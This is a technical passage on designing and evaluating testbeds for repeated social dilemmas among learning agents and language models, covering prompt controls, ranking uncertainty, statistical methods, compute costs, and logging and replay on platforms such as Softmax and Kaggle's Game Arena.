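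Recognizing the game is less of a problem in a testbed that compares agents than in a simulation of human society. The entrants to Axelrod's second tournament knew the results of the first, and nobody considered that cheating. Recognition matters when an operator claims that an agent learned its strategy during the run, or that it would behave the same way in a real negotiation with similar incentives.

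### Controls to build in

The easiest control is to rename the moves. Gao and Raffo called them blue and yellow and never mentioned prisoners. By contrast, the standard prompt in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) names the game, casts the model as Prisoner A and gives the payoffs as years in prison.

Neutral names for the moves don't help if the prompt always lists the cooperative move first. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two moves and changed nothing else, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. The platform should randomise both the names and the order, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* did, and record them with each move. A model that prefers whichever move is listed first will still do so, but randomising keeps that preference from being mistaken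 for cooperation.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied every payoff by the same number. This doesn't change the best strategy, so an agent that responds only to incentives should play the same way. A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, raising R to 6 and S to 2 in the standard table makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. Bin Tareaf ran a version in which cooperation was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds, as if it were following the familiar pattern of defecting at the end. Three of the ten models with usable results behaved this way.

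Bin Tareaf found a similar sign of memory in the ultimatum game, where one player offers a share of 100 points and the responder accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so accepting made sense only for offers of at least 40. Just one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning, used that threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the one people use in the ordinary game. Bin Tareaf could see this only because the responders faced a fixed schedule of offers, and planted probes serve the same purpose in a repeated dilemma.

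In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, the aggressive attitude took over more often when the prompt disguised the whole setting than when it described the game directly. This held for all four models, whichever population they started from. The strategies within each attitude also became more varied in how often they cooperated. One explanation is that the language of game theory leads models to use a few textbook rules, while a trade negotiation doesn't. But the extra step of translating the plan into the game may have added some of the variety. A testbed can avoid that step by disguising the prompt for each move. It should also run the same match undisguised to measure the effect of the disguise.

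Finally, the operator should check how much a prompt's wording affects the results when its content stays the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave pairs of identical models a short description of their character and varied only its format. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 percent of rounds with a plain description and in 23 percent with a more descriptive version. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the game had smaller effects, up to 19 points.

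In Bin Tareaf's tests, only 8 of 71 changes to format alone had a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 changes to the content of the prompt or other parts of the design. One of those 111 changes, asking the model to reason step by step, cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. An operator can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so the testbed has to treat the exact prompt as part of the agent and any new wording as a new entry.

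Testing the wording only against baseline strategies isn't enough. Ye and colleagues also had each model play Tit for Tat, a random player, Always Cooperate and Always Defect. The wording change that lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points against its own copy shifted it by an average of 27 points against these opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to the wording against their own copies, while DeepSeek-v3.2 was less sensitive. Three of the four baselines ignore the model's moves, whereas a copy can respond to each extra defection with another.

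## How rankings depend on the field, the noise and the number of runs

Even fixed strategies can change places in a ranking. Axelrod played his second tournament only once, and less than a point per match separated first place from second. Some of the programs chose moves at random, so different random draws could have produced a different winner.

### Axelrod's second tournament, 25,000 times over

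Knight and colleagues measured the role of luck by running the tournament 25,000 times with the original 63 programs. Tit for Tat won 63 percent of the repetitions, Otto Borufsen's entry, k42r, won 31 percent, and seven other programs won the rest. Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points a round and k42r 2.861, a gap of less than three points over a match of average length. Tit for Tat was the strongest entry in this field, but any single tournament had more than a one-in-three chance of a different winner.

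The rest of the table changed less. Forty of the 63 programs finished in a different place than in 1980, but most moved only one to three places, and the same program came last. A single tournament could separate good entries from bad ones but could not reliably rank the leaders.

Repeating a tournament can also show that luck is unlikely to explain a program's rank. Champion came second in 1980, but in the reruns, which used a corrected version of its code, it finished ahead of the second- or third-placed program in only one of the 25,000 tournaments. A difference between the surviving code and the code that Axelrod ran is a more plausible explanation for its original rank than chance.

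### Adding entrants

Knight and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if Axelrod had received up to four more entries. They took 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and considered every way of adding one, two, three or four of them, about 78.8 million fields in all:

| Strategies added | Number of fields | Tit for Tat first | k42r first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
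| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

The researchers recalculated the scores for each field from the 250 repetitions of the 272-strategy tournament, rather than playing 78.8 million tournaments. This works because a fixed agent plays the same way against a given opponent regardless of who else has entered. It would fail with learning agents, which carry what they learn from one opponent into their matches with the next.

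Tit for Tat's shares of 63 percent before one strategy joins and 85 percent after measure different things, although Knight and colleagues describe the change as an increase. The second figure is 177 of 209 fields (84.7 percent), with one winner per field, which suggests that the scores were averaged over the repetitions. So the 63 percent is how often Tit for Tat wins a single tournament, where luck affects the result, while the 85 percent is how often it still wins when the field changes, after averaging has removed most of that luck.

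Tit for Tat lost 32 of the 209 fields with one newcomer. If each of those 32 strategies always kept it from first place and the other 177 never did, Tit for Tat would win 71.7 percent of the fields with two newcomers and 60.6 percent of those with three. Both percentages almost exactly match the published figures in the table. For four newcomers, the same calculation gives 51 percent, but the published figure is 75. Knight and colleagues do not explain this higher win rate, so the last row needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of robustness.

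Rankings depend more on which strategies enter than on how many. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, Tit for Tat fell to fourth. A generous zero-determinant strategy, which enforces a fixed relation between the two players' scores, came first, followed by k42r and generous Tit for Tat.

Rankings of language models also depend on the field. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) added hidden rules to Clean Up and Harvest, such as which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. They tested eight recent models in teams of five copies, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games, so a leaderboard of single-model teams would rank it first. They then put five different models into one team. In Harvest, Claude's return dropped to the level of the others because its teammates stripped the apple patches before it could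 benefit from its restraint. In Clean Up, it kept cleaning the river and earned far less than it had among its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

### One percent noise

A match of 151 rounds contains 302 moves, so 1 percent noise causes about three accidents on average, and the chance of none is 5 percent.

Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with this much noise. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the ranking changed substantially. The program k42r dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of Tit for Tat, probably because it has a rule for ending the cycles of retaliation that noise sets off. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, slightly less than average, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70 percent.

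Knight and colleagues point out that this comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, because many would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included noise. Some did so anyway, and features that were useless in the cooperative field of 1980 became valuable once noise could change moves. In the 272-strategy field, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th without noise, fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent.

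A tournament also needs more matches when there is noise. Without noise, two programs that never choose at random play the same match every time, so one match of each length is enough. Once noise can change a move, every pairing needs repeating.

### A testbed for learning algorithms

Before Zawadzki and colleagues built the MultiAgent Learning Testbed, most comparisons of learning algorithms were small. One tested two algorithms on one game in a single run. With the testbed, the experimenter chooses the algorithms, the families of games and the number of rounds, and the software makes each match a separate job so that a computer cluster can run them in parallel.

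Zawadzki and colleagues drew their 600 games from 13 families, with between two and ten moves per player. Many of the games are asymmetric, so each of the 11 algorithms played every algorithm, including itself, in both roles. That makes 11 × 11 × 600 = 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds. The experiment took about a third of a processor-year, or seven days on the cluster, which is roughly 700 rounds per second on one processor.

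Zawadzki and colleagues tested a plain version of Q-learning that ignored earlier rounds and kept one value per move, yet it was the best algorithm, or statistically tied for best, in 10 of the 13 families. It beat algorithms designed specifically for playing against other learners. Its narrow overall lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant, but both were clearly ahead of the other nine algorithms. They took most settings from earlier publications without tuning them, which may have favoured Q-learning, because it has only three settings and they are easy to choose.

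They ran each match only once, although many of the algorithms make random choices. With a fixed amount of computing time, repeating matches would have meant testing fewer games. Suppose an algorithm's true average score varies between games with variance G, and its score in any one game varies between runs with variance S. With *k* games and *s* runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

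G/*k* + S/(*ks*).

The budget fixes the total number of runs, *ks*, so the second term is the same however the experimenter divides them. The first term shrinks only with more games. For example, if G is 0.04 and S is 0.01, a hundred games played once each give a standard error of 0.022, while ten games played ten times each give 0.064.

The argument applies to averages over many games. To learn how a randomised algorithm behaves in one particular match, a researcher has to repeat that match. A testbed with a single payoff table has only one game to sample, but the same reasoning favours adding new opponents over repeating matches with the old ones.

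Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, tested Q-learning in a different field, and it came ninth out of twelve. They attribute the drop to the other players, though they also used different games, with payoffs drawn at random. They then changed the algorithm to give recent payoffs more weight than old ones and to take the previous round into account. This version came first in a later experiment with twelve players. A scoreboard should therefore list an agent's settings and what it remembers, because "Q-learning" alone is too vague a label.

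Bouzy and Métivier also tried to make rankings less dependent on weak opponents. They removed the last-placed algorithm, deleted the points that the others had earned against it, ranked the remaining algorithms again, and repeated this until one was left. An agent then can't stay on top merely by exploiting an opponent that has been eliminated. A platform can compute this ranking from saved scores with little extra computation and publish it next to the ordinary one. However, deleting the points doesn't remove what learning agents learned from the eliminated opponent.

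### Counting and sampling matches

In a round robin where every agent also plays its own copy, N agents need

N(N + 1)/2

matches. That is 2,016 for 63 agents and 500,500 for 1,000 agents. In Axelrod's second tournament, each pair played five matches with a combined length of 755 rounds. On the same schedule, 63 agents play about 1.5 million rounds and 1,000 agents play about 378 million. Sixteen times as many agents need about 250 times as many rounds.

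Sampling opponents reduces this cost. If each of the 1,000 agents plays 50 randomly chosen opponents, there are 25,000 pairings, a twentieth of the full number. But an agent may then draw an unusually easy or hard set of opponents. If its score varies between opponents with a standard deviation of σ, and it meets K of the N agents, the standard error that sampling adds is approximately

(σ/√K) × √(1 − K/N).

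With a standard deviation of 0.8 points per round, a random sample of 50 opponents gives a standard error of 0.11 and a 95 percent margin of about ±0.22. In the reruns of Axelrod's tournament, first place and 15th were 0.135 points per round apart. A sample of this size can therefore distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the strong ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 865 of the 1,000 opponents.

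It's better to have every agent play the same panel of 50 opponents. The panel may be easier or harder than the whole field, but it is the same for everyone, so most of the error cancels out when the operator compares two agents. If the difference between two similar agents' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across opponents, the standard error of their average difference is about 0.03. This method takes about 49,000 pairings instead of 25,000, because the panel members have to play everyone.

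A well-chosen panel can be much smaller. Axelrod found that a weighted sum of each program's scores against just five of the entries accounted for 98 percent of the variation in overall scores. When Knight and colleagues refitted the weights to the reproduced scores, the figure was 96 percent. But Axelrod could identify these five only after playing the full tournament, and a new field may need a different five. An operator could run one full round robin, choose the panel from the results, and check it again whenever the field changes a lot.

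All this assumes that sampling affects only what the operator measures. When agents learn during the run, sampling also affects their experience, and an agent that never meets a defector may never learn to retaliate. The operator can still sample freely when frozen copies of the agents play outside the run.

### Why the whole run is the unit

Each match between fixed agents is a separate piece of evidence, but when agents learn, a chance event early in a run can affect agents that were not involved in it. If one agent defects while exploring, its partner may learn to cooperate less, including with its next partner. After a few thousand matches, every agent's score may partly reflect that first defection.

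Suppose a population settles into cooperation in half of its runs, with everyone earning about 3 points a round, and into defection in the other half, with everyone earning about 1. The average over many runs is then about 2. A single run with 1,000 agents will give a mean near 3 or near 1, and because the agents' scores are so similar, the usual formula will give a tiny standard error. Adding agents would shrink the standard error further without bringing the mean closer to 2.

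A standard formula shows how much information the agents in one run really provide. If any two agents' scores have a correlation of ρ across runs, then *n* agents are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent observations of the average score. With a correlation of just 0.1, a run with 1,000 agents is worth 9.9 observations, and one with 10,000 agents is worth 10.0. The only way past that limit is to start again with new seeds, so that the starting values, pairings and exploration all differ.

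Guo, Fang and colleagues ran three seeds for each model and game, with five trials per seed and five agents per trial. This gives 75 scores but only three independent observations, because the agents in a trial share a river or an orchard and their notes carry over from one trial to the next. The researchers correctly averaged over the five agents first and then showed the spread across seeds, but three seeds can support only large differences.

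The MultiAgent Learning Testbed did not have this problem, because its algorithms started afresh in every match. A designer can also reset all agents between matches, but that removes the long-term learning that most such platforms are built to show.

### Confidence intervals for a ranking

To compare agents A and B over M runs, the operator subtracts B's average score from A's in each run. This gives M differences, with mean *d* and standard deviation *s*. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference is

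*d* ± *t* × *s*/√M,

where *t* comes from the t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 4.30 for three runs and approaches 1.96 as M grows. Taking the difference within each run removes whatever raised or lowered both scores together, such as a collapse of cooperation.

The table gives the margin of error when *s* is 0.1 points per round. The last column gives the lowest long-run win rate for A that a 95 percent interval includes if A finishes ahead of B in every run.

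| Runs | Margin for the difference | Lowest win rate after winning every run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 0.25 | 29% |
| 10 | ± 0.07 | 69% |
| 30 | ± 0.04 | 88% |
| 100 | ± 0.02 | 96% |

If A wins all three of three runs, B could still win more often over many runs. Ten runs are enough to show that A usually wins, but may not be enough to measure by how much.

For a whole table of agents, bootstrapping is simpler. The operator draws M runs from the M available, with replacement, so some runs repeat and others are left out, and then recalculates the ranking. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of an agent's ranks form its interval. The scoreboard can then show "2nd to 6th" instead of just "4th". *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that assist people, uses bootstrapped intervals over 16 seeds for its average scores. With only three runs the method is nearly useless, because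 only ten different combinations can be drawn.

Comparing every pair of agents produces false discoveries. Sixty-three agents form 1,953 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, about 98 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 percent level. An operator can avoid most of these false discoveries by testing only a few comparisons chosen before the run, such as each learning agent against Tit for Tat.

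Knight and colleagues repeated the tournament 25,000 times, far more than they needed to identify the most frequent winner. About 65 tournaments would have given them an 80 percent chance of showing that Tit for Tat wins more often than k42r. The extra repetitions narrowed the estimate of Tit for Tat's share of wins to within about 0.6 percentage points. They were also useful for observing rare events, such as wins by the eight programs other than Tit for Tat that occasionally came first.

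### What the runs cost

Repeating training runs now takes little time for small neural networks. Much of the speedup comes from JAX, a library that compiles Python programs to run on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of copies of a game at once. *JaxMARL* (2023) reports that 1,024 complete training runs on a simple team task finished in 198 seconds, while a single run in an older package took an hour and ten minutes.

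Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, did the same for grid-world social dilemmas. These are their speeds in steps per second, with agents moving at random:

| Game | Melting Pot, one copy | SocialJax, one copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |
| Harvest (open map) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |

A single copy runs more slowly than the original, so the whole gain comes from running many copies side by side. This suits a testbed that needs many independent runs better than one that needs a single very large run. Adding agents to each copy takes more memory but hardly affects the speed. Harvest still ran at 780,000 steps per second with 20 agents instead of the usual seven.

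Learning is much slower than random play. Training for a billion steps of the Coin Game in SocialJax took just under three hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 93,000 steps per second. Guo, Shi and colleagues estimate that the older software would have taken 150 to 1,300 hours. At SocialJax's training speed, the 378 million rounds of a 1,000-agent round robin would take a little over an hour, although 1,000 separate neural networks would need far more memory than the two in the Coin Game.

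Large learning populations are feasible too. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) reports training 1,000 agents in 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents exchange opinions rather than play a social dilemma, so this is only a rough guide, but at that speed 30 runs would take less than a day.

Language models are much slower to run than small learning networks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports running times for both in one coordination game. The small networks completed a billion training steps in under two days on one graphics processor. Playing 20 seeds with one language model at one difficulty level took 10 to 30 hours on three processors, without any training.

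In *OpenSocialJax*, five agents act for up to 400 steps in each of five trials, so one episode can take 10,000 model calls. Running eight models in two games with three seeds takes up to 480,000 calls, which helps explain why there were only three seeds.

A round robin costs even more. Sixty-three language models on Axelrod's schedule make about 3 million calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, one run would cost about $3,000 and 30 runs about $91,000. A single run with 1,000 models would cost about $756,000.

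Long matches also raise the price of each call, because the prompt has to contain the history. If the prompt includes every earlier round before each move, the model processes a total of 19,900 past rounds in a 200-round match, compared with 4,900 in four 50-round matches. Showing only the last few rounds is cheaper, but it changes what the agent can learn.

Having the models write their strategies as code in advance avoids these costs. This let *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulate such large populations. People can also read and test the code before it plays. But fixed strategies can't show how a language model's play changes with experience.

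### More agents, more runs or more rounds

A total of 378 million rounds is enough for one round robin with 1,000 agents or about 248 with 63 agents each. The 248 smaller runs are far better for ranking a given set of learning agents, because they provide 248 independent observations instead of one. They are also better for estimating how often a population ends up cooperating. If an outcome occurs in 5 percent of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

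Large populations are necessary when size is part of the question. A field of 63 can't contain a strategy that only one agent in 200 uses, and it can't show whether cooperation that holds in small groups survives in large ones. The operator can't safely extrapolate from small groups either, since the language models that partly sustained cooperation in groups of four ended up playing selfishly in large groups. The experiment still needs several runs at each size to distinguish an effect of size from chance.

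More rounds help when agents are still learning. Bouzy and Métivier ranked the same 12 algorithms after different numbers of rounds, from 100 to 3 million. Three fast learners, including the classic method fictitious play, led after 100 rounds. Three slower learners had overtaken them after a million, and the leader changed twice between 10,000 and a million rounds. Most ranks had settled by about 30,000 rounds, but only under the elimination method. A ranking of learning agents should therefore include the number of rounds played, and a chart of rank against rounds is better still.

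Longer runs don't always favour the same kind of agent. In *OpenSocialJax*, almost every model earned more in the second trial of Clean Up than in the first, but several then earned less as more of their agents left the cleaning to others. Stopping after two trials would have made those models look better than they did after five.

An operator can use a small pilot to choose the number of runs. Ten runs give a rough value for *s*, the standard deviation of the difference between two agents' scores. Measuring that difference to within *h* points per round takes about (1.96 × *s*/*h*)² runs. If *s* is 0.1, a margin of 0.02 points requires about 96 runs, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 384.

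## Recording runs and showing them live

If cooperation collapses in three runs out of a hundred, finding the moves that started the collapse requires records made during those runs. Testing the agents afterwards won't help much, because they no longer play as they did then.

### One round from the simulator to the screen

Suppose a Q-learner is playing Tit for Tat in a noisy prisoner's dilemma, and both cooperated in round 56. Round 57 then goes as follows:

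1. The simulator shows each agent what the rules allow it to see, in this case the two moves of round 56.
2. Each agent returns a move. Both choose to cooperate.
3. The simulator draws random numbers to decide whether noise flips either move. It flips the Q-learner's, so the Q-learner defects.
4. The simulator looks up the payoffs, 5 for the Q-learner and 0 for Tit for Tat, and draws another number to decide whether the match continues.
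5. It adds all of this to the log.
6. The Q-learner updates its value estimates.
7. A separate program reads the new log entry and updates the averages, and the observer's screen redraws its curves.

The screen shows the Q-learner's score rising. Tit for Tat will retaliate in round 58 for a defection that the Q-learner played but did not choose. An observer who had only the moves played would wrongly blame the Q-learner for choosing to defect.

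The program in step 7 should be separate from the simulator because researchers think of new measures long after a run has ended. Zawadzki and colleagues split work with the MultiAgent Learning Testbed into five stages: choosing the settings, writing a job file for each match, running the matches, calculating the measures, and plotting the results. The fourth stage reads only saved data, so researchers can add a measure without running new matches if the saved data include what it needs.

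A live platform can work the same way if its log is append-only, so that programs can add entries but never change them. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a log for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles that language models play on the data-science site Kaggle. Each entry specifies who may see it, and a central program forwards it only to those players. The same log can then serve both players and spectators, and it records what each player had been shown at each moment.

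### What the record has to hold

Some items can be left out of the log because anyone can work them out later:

| Item | If the platform doesn't store it |
|---|---|
| Payoffs, scores, cooperation rates | Anyone can recalculate them from the moves and the payoff table |
| What each agent saw | A complete log and the visibility rules are enough to recover it |
| Prompts to a language model | The template and the history are enough to recover them |
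| Moves played, moves intended | Only a rerun can recover them |
| The learner's internal state | Only a rerun of all the learning can recover it |
| Random seeds | Lost |
| Agents' code, settings and versions | Lost |
| A hosted language model's replies and exact version | Lost |

A rerun requires both the code and the seeds, so an operator who loses either can't recover anything in the table that depends on a rerun.

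Storing the intended move takes one extra bit. If an agent means to defect in 1 percent of rounds and noise flips 1 percent of all moves, half of its recorded defections are accidents. Moves supplied by the platform also need to be marked. In Game Arena's poker, the platform automatically checks or folds for a model that returns two illegal actions in a row. If the log contained only the final action, readers could mistake the model's confusion for caution. In chess, a model gets four attempts at a legal move before it forfeits the game, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count the extra attempts as a measure of reliability.

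Versions matter because two programs with the same name and published description can behave differently. Zawadzki and colleagues rewrote a learning algorithm called AWESOME from its published pseudocode, then compared their version with the original program. Each version played ten games against a random opponent, with 100 runs per game. The results differed significantly in three games, and the rewritten version scored higher in all three. They checked their code at length but never found the cause.

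The same testbed recorded 10,000 rounds from each of its 72,600 matches. These 726 million rounds took up 143 gigabytes, or about 200 bytes each. Recording all 100,000 rounds of every match would have taken about 1.4 terabytes.

Moves took up very little of that space. For each agent and round, the file held the probability of each possible move, the move chosen, the payoff, and the agent's beliefs about its opponent. No game had more than ten moves per player, so both players' moves in a round fit into one byte. The moves of all 7.26 billion rounds would have taken about 7 gigabytes, a twentieth of the space the experimenters used to store a tenth of the rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, four rounds fit into a byte, and a round robin among 1,000 agents on Axelrod's schedule takes about 95 megabytes. Records of moves are small enough that experimenters don't need to discard the early rounds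 of a matrix game to save space.

The agents' probabilities and beliefs are still worth recording, because an observer would otherwise have to estimate them from the moves. A sensible compromise is to record every move and save the agents' internal state at intervals.

Language models produce much more text, but it takes little space to store. At 3 kilobytes per reply, the 3 million calls in a round robin of 63 models fill about 9 gigabytes. The prompts mostly repeat one another, so the platform can store the template once and rebuild each prompt from the history. If it also stores a short checksum of each prompt with the reply, it can check that the rebuilt prompt matches the one the model received.

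### Snapshots, seeds and replays

A snapshot is a copy of everything a learner needs to resume from that point: its value estimates or network weights, its exploration rate, and the state of its random-number generator. A Q-learner that remembers one round has eight value estimates, which take 64 bytes. A thousand such agents take 64 kilobytes per snapshot, so the platform can save them constantly. A thousand neural networks with 100,000 weights each take about 400 megabytes, so the operator has to save fewer snapshots. Snapshots supply the frozen copies that most of the tests above require, but they miss changes that are reversed before the next snapshot. An agent that dropped Tit for Tat and returned to it between two snapshots will seem never to have changed.

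Replaying a run from its seed takes almost no storage. *Design the game*, from Softmax, a research lab that hosts live leagues for AI players, explains what this requires. The game's starting state must depend only on the seed, and each later state only on the previous state and the players' actions. All randomness must come from one generator, never from the computer's clock.

If the user supplies no seed, the game must draw a new one. Softmax warns against programs that replace a missing seed with a constant, because every game then uses the same board without any visible error. The play command in Softmax's older *CoGames* package could cause a similar problem. It used seed 42 by default and generated the map from the same number, so someone who ran thirty games without choosing seeds would have tested the agents on the same map every time.

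Seeds have two drawbacks. First, to show round 300 million, the platform has to simulate every earlier round, or at least every round since the last snapshot. Second, any change to the code can make the rerun diverge from the original. With neural networks, even a different processor may cause this, because it can round numbers differently and a tiny difference may eventually change a move.

A safer method is to save the seed and a log of the players' actions, so that the replay runs the game but not the agents. According to *Observatory*, Softmax's list of games, the viewer's browser re-simulates two of the larger games, a team battle game and a survival game, from the seed and the actions of every tick. Softmax tells users to open a replay with the version recorded for that game, since a newer one may not be able to read it.

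RoboVerse's *Tutorial 8*, a guide to software for simulating robots, says that replaying recorded actions may fail in a different simulator, while replaying stored states always succeeds. In a matrix game the two methods hardly differ, because the history of moves is the state. For a grid world, a platform can log every action and save the full board every few hundred steps, so that viewers can start partway through a run and any replay error is corrected at the next saved board.

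None of this makes a hosted language model repeatable. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reached their models through the providers' public interfaces, with default sampling settings. Each reply involves random draws that happen on the provider's computers and that the tournament's seed doesn't control. Always taking the most probable word removes the draws, but rounding differences can still change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and one different word can change the rest of the reply. The provider can also update the model or withdraw it. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, accordingly promise seeds only "where available" for Kaggle's releases.

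The platform can still replay what the models did. In one of Softmax's party games, four language models submit and judge joke answers. The players' programs make all the model calls outside the game, so the game is deterministic and its replays are exact to the bit. Softmax's game Nomic uses Claude Opus 4.8 as a referee, so replaying it exactly would require the referee's stored rulings as well as the players' moves.

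A replay of this kind shows that a model retaliated in round 30, but not what it would have done if its opponent had cooperated in round 29. To find out, the operator has to send the altered history to the model many times and count how often it gives each answer. This is possible with an open-weight model as long as somebody keeps the weights, but with a hosted model it has to happen before the provider retires the model.

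### What went missing from Axelrod's tournaments

The most studied tournaments in the field are poorly recorded. The code for the first is lost. The entries to the second survive, but Knight and colleagues found that the final program that ran them and its random seed are lost.

Axelrod's article states that each pair played five matches but lists only four lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds). Knight and colleagues calculated a fifth length of 156 from the reported average of 151, since five matches would total 755 rounds and the four listed lengths total 599. If Axelrod rounded the average to a whole number, the fifth match could have lasted anywhere from 154 to 158 rounds.

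The surviving code also differs slightly from the 1980 code. One comment in the Tit for Tat file records that it was typed in March 1979, and another records that Axelrod replaced the code in July 1993. The Champion file contains a line added that same month. No history of the other edits exists.

This matters most for Champion, by Danny Champion, because it came second in 1980 and 12th in the reruns with its bug corrected. It cooperates for ten rounds, then plays Tit for Tat for fifteen. From round 26 it defects only if the opponent has just defected, the opponent's cooperation rate is below 60 percent, and a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds that rate.

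The program never resets its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, and it calculates the cooperation rate by dividing that count by the current round number. Suppose the count carries over 140 cooperative moves from the previous opponent. If the next opponent always defects, the calculated rate stays above 60 percent through round 233, so Champion cooperates in every round from 26 to 233. The corrected version defects in almost all of those rounds.

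If Axelrod ran each match as a separate program, the count started at zero every time and the error did no harm. Knight and colleagues consider two other explanations for Champion's fall, an unrecorded change to its code and a difference between old and new compilers. They also wrote a new version from Axelrod's description, and in all their variants Champion's rank changed more than that of any other leading entry.

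A log of the moves would show whether the bug was active, because it would record what Champion did after round 25 against opponents that defected often. The moves for the whole tournament, about 1.5 million rounds, would fit into 380 kilobytes.

### Softmax's live leagues

Softmax started with the Alignment League Benchmark, which tests how well an agent works with partners it didn't choose. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a platform that draws random teams from submitted policies and gives each team a single score. Because the teams are random, good and bad teammates average out over many games, which makes it possible to credit individual agents. If teams with a certain agent average 50 points and teams without it average 44, the agent adds about 6 points to a team's score.

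Its first game was Cogs vs Clips, in which agents gather resources and hold territory against automated opponents. Softmax ran the competition in seasons. Early stages eliminated weak policies, and later stages sampled the survivors into teams and eliminated more. Since teammates share one score, no agent can gain at a teammate's expense, so the game tests coordination and is not a social dilemma.

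The idea applies to dilemmas if the platform reports both an agent's own score and its partners' scores. In the small tournament between four classic strategies, Always Defect averaged 501 points a match and Tit for Tat averaged 500. Their opponents averaged 125 points against Always Defect and 501 against Tit for Tat.

Softmax has since moved to a broader system called Coworld. *cogames* (2026), a notice published in May, announces that the old package is retired. According to Softmax's *What is a Coworld?*, the platform runs the game and each player in separate containers, which are isolated packages of software. The players connect to the game and send their actions until it ends, and the platform then collects the results, replay and logs. Softmax leaves the rules and replay format to each game's author, while the platform handles uploads, scheduling and access to the records.

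For each game, the platform records which policy version occupied each seat. Softmax defines a version as one uploaded snapshot, so most of the improvement happens between versions, when a person or a coding agent studies the replays and uploads something better. A score curve for a Softmax player should mark every upload so that readers can distinguish a jump caused by new code from one caused by the agent learning.

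Users can also request a batch of games outside the league, against opponents they choose. A testbed would test frozen copies this way. Softmax advises users to save the request, results, replays, logs and a short verdict for every such evaluation, so they can later work out from the files alone why a policy changed. Only an agent's owner can see its logs, and only Softmax's staff can see some detailed statistics. Softmax's *Coworld*, the guide to the current package, adds that none of these records are kept for casual games.

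Softmax describes every game as a live league with ranked matches and public replays. Its page for *Battle Royale*, a shooting game for up to 16 players, offered a replay from batch number 3,389, a set of games that had finished four minutes earlier. The next batch was due in about an hour. A table beside the replay showed each player's rating and how far it was from the rating of the player above.

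Very little of this concerns repeated social dilemmas. Softmax lists 44 games, several of them variants of one another. They include shooters, farming games, StarCraft and versions of Catan and Werewolf. None is described as a repeated prisoner's dilemma or any other matrix game. Three come fairly close:

- In Cogherence, language models mine resources, make promises that bind nobody, and bid for one "heart" per turn.
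- In Cogsul, players elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds.
- In Polis, they build shared data centres and vote on laws.

All three can reward cooperation, but the player with the most hearts wins, so mutual gains help a player only if they move that player ahead of another. Softmax offers an example to follow for recording and replaying games. Anyone may add a game to the platform, but a researcher who wants a repeated dilemma would have to write it.

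### Kaggle's Game Arena

Kaggle's arena focuses more on measurement. Its operators choose the language models, run them, and publish the results in numbered or dated releases. According to Plomecka and colleagues, a release includes the raw games, the outcomes read from them, a report on which pairings still have few games, the ratings with their confidence intervals, and the schedule of upcoming matches. Each release fixes the versions of the games, models, prompts, scoring rules and parsers (the programs that read moves from the models' replies). If the program around a model changes, the model enters again as a new contestant.

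These practices suit a testbed for social dilemmas better than the games themselves do, because all but one of the ten games in November 2026 have a zero-sum result at some level. The exception is Bargaining. The Coin Game on the list differs from the dilemma of the same name described earlier in that two teams compete, each made up of two copies of the same model.

The arena's otherwise careful record also contains a mistake in the unit it counts. To save money, Kaggle's scheduler runs fewer matches between two models once there is strong evidence of which is stronger, and this saved 61.7 percent of the matches. But in the two team games, it counted each match as four records, which overstated the evidence and therefore the savings. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9 percent, so the mistake barely affected the total. It would matter more in a table of scores, because counting every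 match four times makes the standard error half as large as it should be.

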